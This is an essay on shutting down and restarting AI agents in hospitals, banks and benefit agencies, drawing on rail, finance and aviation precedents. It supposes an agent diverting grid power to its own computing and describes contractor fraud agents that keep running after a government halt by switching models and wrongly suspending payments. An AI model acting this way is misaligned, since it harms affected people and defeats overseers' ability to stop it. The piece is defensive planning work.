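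A machine can still be dangerous after it stops. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air leaked out, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's transport department responded with rules on how to secure a train after it stops.

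An AI agent can leave a similar hazard when it stops. Suppose a hospital's agent is replacing one of a patient's drugs with another, and it loses access to its model after cancelling the old prescription but before ordering the new one. The patient is then left without either drug. This agent is in a safe state when every prescription is either unchanged or fully changed, and a nurse has a list of any that are in doubt.

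To reach that state, the hospital would stop giving the agent new tasks, let it finish or reverse its current step, and cancel its scheduled tasks and queued messages. It would then revoke the agent's credentials, stop the program and keep a copy of its records. This order assumes the agent is behaving properly. If it is doing harm, the hospital should revoke the credentials first and repair half-finished work afterwards. Standards for machinery similarly distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop.

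Halt orders can allow a controlled stop. A US court that halts a dangerous workplace must still let people shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner". An order to halt an AI model could similarly give essential services a few hours of limited access to close open tasks, unless the model itself is the danger.

Stopping a train endangers the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails. The charges went off under the next train and warned its driver to stop. If the driver then received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

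People who raise an alarm also need to know that someone has received it. On current trains, if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can continue to the next platform, where it is safer to get out. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

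Services that rely on each other's AI agents need similar warnings. If a hospital halts an agent that allocates beds, ambulance crews may keep bringing patients to full wards because the agent's last message listed free beds. The agent could confirm to ambulance controllers every few minutes that its information is current. If the confirmations stopped, the controllers would telephone the hospital.

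### Work that people may no longer know how to do

Ireland's public health service has shown that hospitals can work without computers, though slowly. In May 2021 it switched off all its IT systems to contain a ransomware attack. Staff went back to paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and restoring nearly all the systems took more than four months. The computers had held the records, but doctors and nurses still knew how to make the decisions. Paper forms would not have been enough if an AI system had been making those decisions too.

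There is some evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But these doctors still did the examinations themselves, and skills might fade faster where an agent does the whole job.

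In public administration, the loss of skill may be harder to notice. An experienced benefits officer knows which documents a claimant may reasonably lack and which exceptions the law allows. If an AI agent decides all the routine claims for five years, the agency may have few staff left who have ever decided one. The agency can slow this loss by having staff decide a random sample of routine claims by hand, which would also show how often the agent's decisions differ from theirs.

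Companies may not know which of their operations would stop if an AI system were shut down. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* advises them to list the models used in important processes, along with each model's provider and the data and systems connected to it, and then to prepare fallbacks for the most important processes. The list also has to cover other AI systems that an agent uses as assistants. As Reed and colleagues point out, an agent can recruit these itself, and some may be untrustworthy.

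Few companies seem ready. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals reported having no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in this result, but even half that figure would be worrying. If a company cannot stop an agent, it cannot be sure it has switched to a fallback, because the agent may still be changing the records that staff are using.

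Perez found no law that requires a hospital, bank or utility to be able to deliver its service without AI. He would require each to maintain a minimum level of service without it, such as deciding which patients need treatment first, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. Separate rules for each sector would define that level. The regulator also needs a plan, since it may otherwise depend on the model it wants to halt.

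### What finance offers, and how well it has worked

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries required large banks to plan for failure. In a resolution plan, or "living will", a bank identifies the functions that customers and markets cannot do without, such as payments. It lists the staff, computer systems and contracts that each function depends on, and shows how the functions would continue while the authorities sold, refinanced or closed the rest of the bank. The bank also needs enough money for this process, and its supply contracts should not end merely because the process has begun. Regulators review the plan and can demand changes.

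This approach has had mixed results in real failures. In June 2017 European authorities sold Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank, to Santander overnight for one euro, and its branches opened as usual the next morning. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Both banks kept serving their customers only because another large bank could take them over within days.

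A resolution plan would suit an AI provider that ran out of money. An independent trustee could hold a copy of the model weights and the software needed to run them, so that a cloud company could keep the service going for, say, 90 days. Thieves could target the copy too, so this makes sense only for providers that essential services cannot quickly replace. The plan would be wrong for a model that a government had halted as dangerous, because the cloud company would be running the same dangerous model.

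The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for every technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The firm must find an alternative, plan how to get its data back and move the service, and test the plan. Its contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier continues to serve it.

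DORA's transition period would not help much if a government ordered an AI provider to stop, because the provider could no longer lawfully serve anyone. A firm given ninety minutes' notice needs a fallback that is already set up. Switching models also takes more than moving data, because instructions written for one model may produce different decisions on another. A bank that plans to switch should regularly run both models on the same cases and have staff examine the differences.

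A short outage does not really test a firm's exit strategy for a supplier that never returns. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a failure at a major cloud provider affected numerous financial firms in October 2025. Service returned within about a day, long before a bank could have moved to another supplier, so the outage tested only whether firms could cope until the supplier recovered.

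Regulators also supervise some suppliers directly. The EU has designated 19 as critical under DORA, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend their use of a critical supplier's service. But *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers may be limited.

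Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. To designate one, the Treasury writes to the company, allows three months for a response and decides within another three, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

A designated company must map the resources behind its critical services and plan how it would end those services, according to FinregE's *PS16/24*. It must also test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) adds that the company must keep regulators and customers informed during such an incident. Its customers remain responsible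 for their own contingency plans.

The first four designations, of companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, took effect on 13 July 2026, so the regime has little track record. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other companies (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated providers. Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models, but designation does not automatically cover those models because the regulators oversee only services that are systemic for finance. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The Treasury would have to start early,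 because a new model can become widely used in less than six months.

Most of the British duties would suit an AI provider. Mapping would show which customers depend on a model, and the duty to communicate would require the provider to warn them. But the regime is meant to keep services running, so an AI provider should also have to show that it can stop its service safely, including for one group of customers at a time.

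### When the stop comes late or reaches only some agents

An emergency stop helps only if someone recognises the need for it. When alarms sounded at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed the high pressure to a common, long-standing problem. The cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers. Attackers may also compromise the stop itself. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram its safety controllers. They discovered it only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down.

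Perez therefore proposes a second layer of reform, which assumes that some stops will fail. He borrows the idea from climate policy, in which governments try to reduce emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Equipment under an agent's control would have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present could use without a password. The law would also require a delay before some actions became final, much as a bank can hold a payment, but only where the possible harm justified it. A deleted file, for example, would stay recoverable for a time.

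Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. They need the practice because an agent may have been altering records for weeks before anyone noticed, so last night's copy would contain the same errors. Perez would give individuals a right to keep copies of their own medical and financial records where no agent can access them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2025) takes a similar approach to his. It argues that restricting access to a dangerous AI capability becomes harder as the cost of developing it falls. It sorts society's responses into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. This framework covers much more than shutdowns, but it is useful for checking whether a plan relies too heavily on shutting a system down.

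Perez describes a hypothetical agent that allocates electricity and diverts it from a country's desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent does not restore the water at once, because the plants need days to recover. The country could avoid the harm by never giving the agent control over the plants' power supply, or defend against it by having separate equipment reject any instruction to cut their power. The remedy is several days of stored water, which works even if nobody manages to halt the agent. Water supplies can also fail this way without AI, as when a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

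If agents are still running somewhere, a service can block their access to its records and payments without knowing where they are. It also needs internal divisions between its systems so that it can isolate one department without closing the others. During the 2021 ransomware attack, Ireland's health service switched off all its IT systems, which helped to contain the attack but also took working systems away from staff.

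Drills can make people quicker to use an emergency stop. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. A single case proves little, but it is encouraging because a rule alone is often not enough to make people act. For example, pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

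A useful drill for an AI shutdown would come without notice and take place with the most senior official unreachable. The organisers would leave a few harmless test agents running to see whether staff found them, and would time the drill until staff had completed the first case by hand.

Other countries may need a warning as well, since customers abroad got none when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that may affect them. A similar notice for AI could name the model or service, describe what it did, and give the time of any cut-off and a 24-hour contact. If the problem is a way around a model's safeguards, officials should send the technical details separately and in confidence, because a public notice could teach others the method.

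### A payments agency with ninety minutes' notice

Suppose an agency pays pensions and benefits to two million people. Every working day it receives 6,000 new claims and changes of circumstances. Its 340 AI agents decide 5,400 of them, and 50 specialists decide the rest. A contractor runs another 60 agents that look for fraud and can suspend payments. At 1:30 pm on a Thursday, the main model's provider tells the agency that a government order will end all access to the model at 3:00. Banks need Friday's payment file by 6:00.

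| Time | What the agency does | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 pm | Stops giving agents new cases and calls the provider on a number it already has | Duty controller | The notice alone, because a pause is easy to undo |
| 2:00 pm | Has agents finish or reverse open cases, and copies the case list and payment file offline | Duty controller | The provider's confirmation |
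| 2:30 pm | Moves to minimum service | Chief executive | The number of trained staff and urgent claims |
| 3:00 pm | Loses the model and revokes its own agents' credentials | Duty controller | A list of any cases still open |
| 3:20 pm | Blocks the contractor from changing payments | Duty controller | 35 new suspensions since 3:00 |
| 4:00 pm | Restores those 35 payments, except any to a new bank account | Head of payments | Last month's payment file |
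| 5:30 pm | Sends Friday's payment file to the banks | Head of payments | Totals that match last month's, apart from known changes |
| 6:30 pm | Informs the public, the finance ministry and pension agencies abroad | Chief executive | A confirmed list of affected services |
| 9:00 pm | Confirms that the contractor's agents have stopped | Duty controller | The contractor's server records and the agency's own logs |
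| Friday, 8:00 am | Starts deciding urgent claims by hand | Head of claims | A list of claimants with no other income |

The contractor's agents kept running because their program switched automatically to another company's model when the main one stopped responding. This would have been sensible in an ordinary outage, but this was a halt. Nobody had checked whether the second model could judge fraud properly, and it began suspending people who had done nothing wrong. Providers could help by sending a distinct message when a government has ordered a halt. An agent program could then switch models after a technical fault but wait for a person to decide after a halt.

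The duty controller did not wait for the contractor to find its agents. Waiting until 9:00 pm would have allowed about 630 suspensions, at the rate of 35 every 20 minutes. The controller could act quickly because the agency had given that post the power to block any outside access to its payment system without approval from the chief executive or the contractor.

Payments to people already receiving benefits come first. Ordinary software can calculate most of them from last month's file, without AI. If the agency wrongly pays someone, it can usually recover the money from later payments, whereas wrongly withholding a benefit may leave a person without food. If a payment is due to go to a new bank account, staff would telephone the claimant first, because money sent to a thief may be impossible to recover.

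Urgent new claims come next, then other claims, then routine fraud checks. The agency has 100 former claims officers in other jobs who have kept in practice. Together with the 50 specialists, they can decide 1,800 cases a day at 12 cases each. That covers the 900 urgent claims that arrive each day and 900 others, but leaves 4,200 of each day's 6,000 cases undecided. After ten working days, the backlog is 42,000. Once the AI agents are back at full capacity, the agency can decide 7,200 cases a day, 1,200 more than it receives, so clearing the backlog takes another 35 working days. The minimum service therefore has to be tolerable for about nine weeks, even though the AI agents are back at full capacity after two.

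The agency cannot judge whether the government was right to halt the model. It can tell the government how many people the halt affects and ask for limited access to finish open cases, but it should begin its own preparations before it gets an answer.

### Conditions for restarting

The return of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good model for restarting an AI system. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019, it let those already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". It set no date for the model's return to service. Boeing had to change the software, and pilots needed new training. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020 after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The FAA needed proof that the danger was gone, but it did not have to wait for the accident investigations to finish.

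Before a restart, the payments agency would have to choose another model or wait for the government to lift the order. It would also need someone independent of the provider to test the repair, staff to check every case that was open at 3:00 pm, and new credentials for the agents. The chief executive would approve the restart but should not certify the repair, because the backlog gives the agency a strong reason to hurry.

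The agents could then return in stages, at first only drafting decisions for staff to check. Even if staff found no serious error in 600 drafts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%, or 27 serious errors a day at full volume, so the agency might let agents decide a tenth of the routine cases before giving them more. The agency also has to pay arrears to people whose benefits it wrongly suspended. It has to correct their records too, or the restarted agents may treat the suspensions as evidence of fraud.

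A government that halts a widely used AI model should publish its conditions for a restart as early as possible. The US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Users of a halted model would also have to choose between waiting and moving elsewhere, and they can't choose sensibly without knowing what the provider has to prove. If the model is unlikely to return within a few weeks, the agency should start the slower move to a permanent replacement, which DORA expects banks to plan for.

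### The cost of spare capacity, and fallbacks that share a model

Having staff from other jobs practise claims work would cost the agency much less than keeping extra claims officers idle. Employing 100 idle officers at $50,000 each would cost $5 million a year. Having 100 people in other jobs practise one day a month would take 1,200 working days a year, equivalent to about five and a half full-time salaries, or roughly $270,000. If the agency loses its model for ten working days once a decade, either group would decide 12,000 extra cases in that time. The idle officers would cost about $4,200 per case and the practised reserve about $230, not counting the other work the reserve staff put aside. The reserve works only if managers protect the monthly practice day when they are busy.

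A second AI model is cheaper still and can handle far more cases, but it may fail at the same time as the first. Suppose an agency has a 5% chance each year of losing its main model, and a 5% chance that the backup is unavailable at that moment for an unrelated reason. It would lose both about once in 400 years. If one in five of the events that remove the main model also removes the backup, it would lose both about once in 83 years.

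Essential services can easily overlook a shared cause of failure. Two products with different names may use the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, or run on the same cloud. Form3, a payments company, says it uses several cloud providers at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Using several clouds protects against a cloud failure, but an AI service running one model on three clouds could still lose it on all of them if the developer withdrew it. An essential service should ask its suppliers which model, developer and host they depend on, and require them to report any change.

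Even an unrelated model may be unavailable. If a government halts a popular model, thousands of customers will turn to competing providers within hours, and those providers may not have enough computing power to serve them all. Essential services could pay in advance for reserved capacity, though they might never need it. Regulators could also give hospitals and benefit agencies priority over less urgent customers in an emergency.

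For the most important functions, the best fallback often uses no AI. A benefits agency, for example, can reuse last month's payment file. The file is out of date and omits new claims, but the agency can pay most people from it no matter which models are unavailable.
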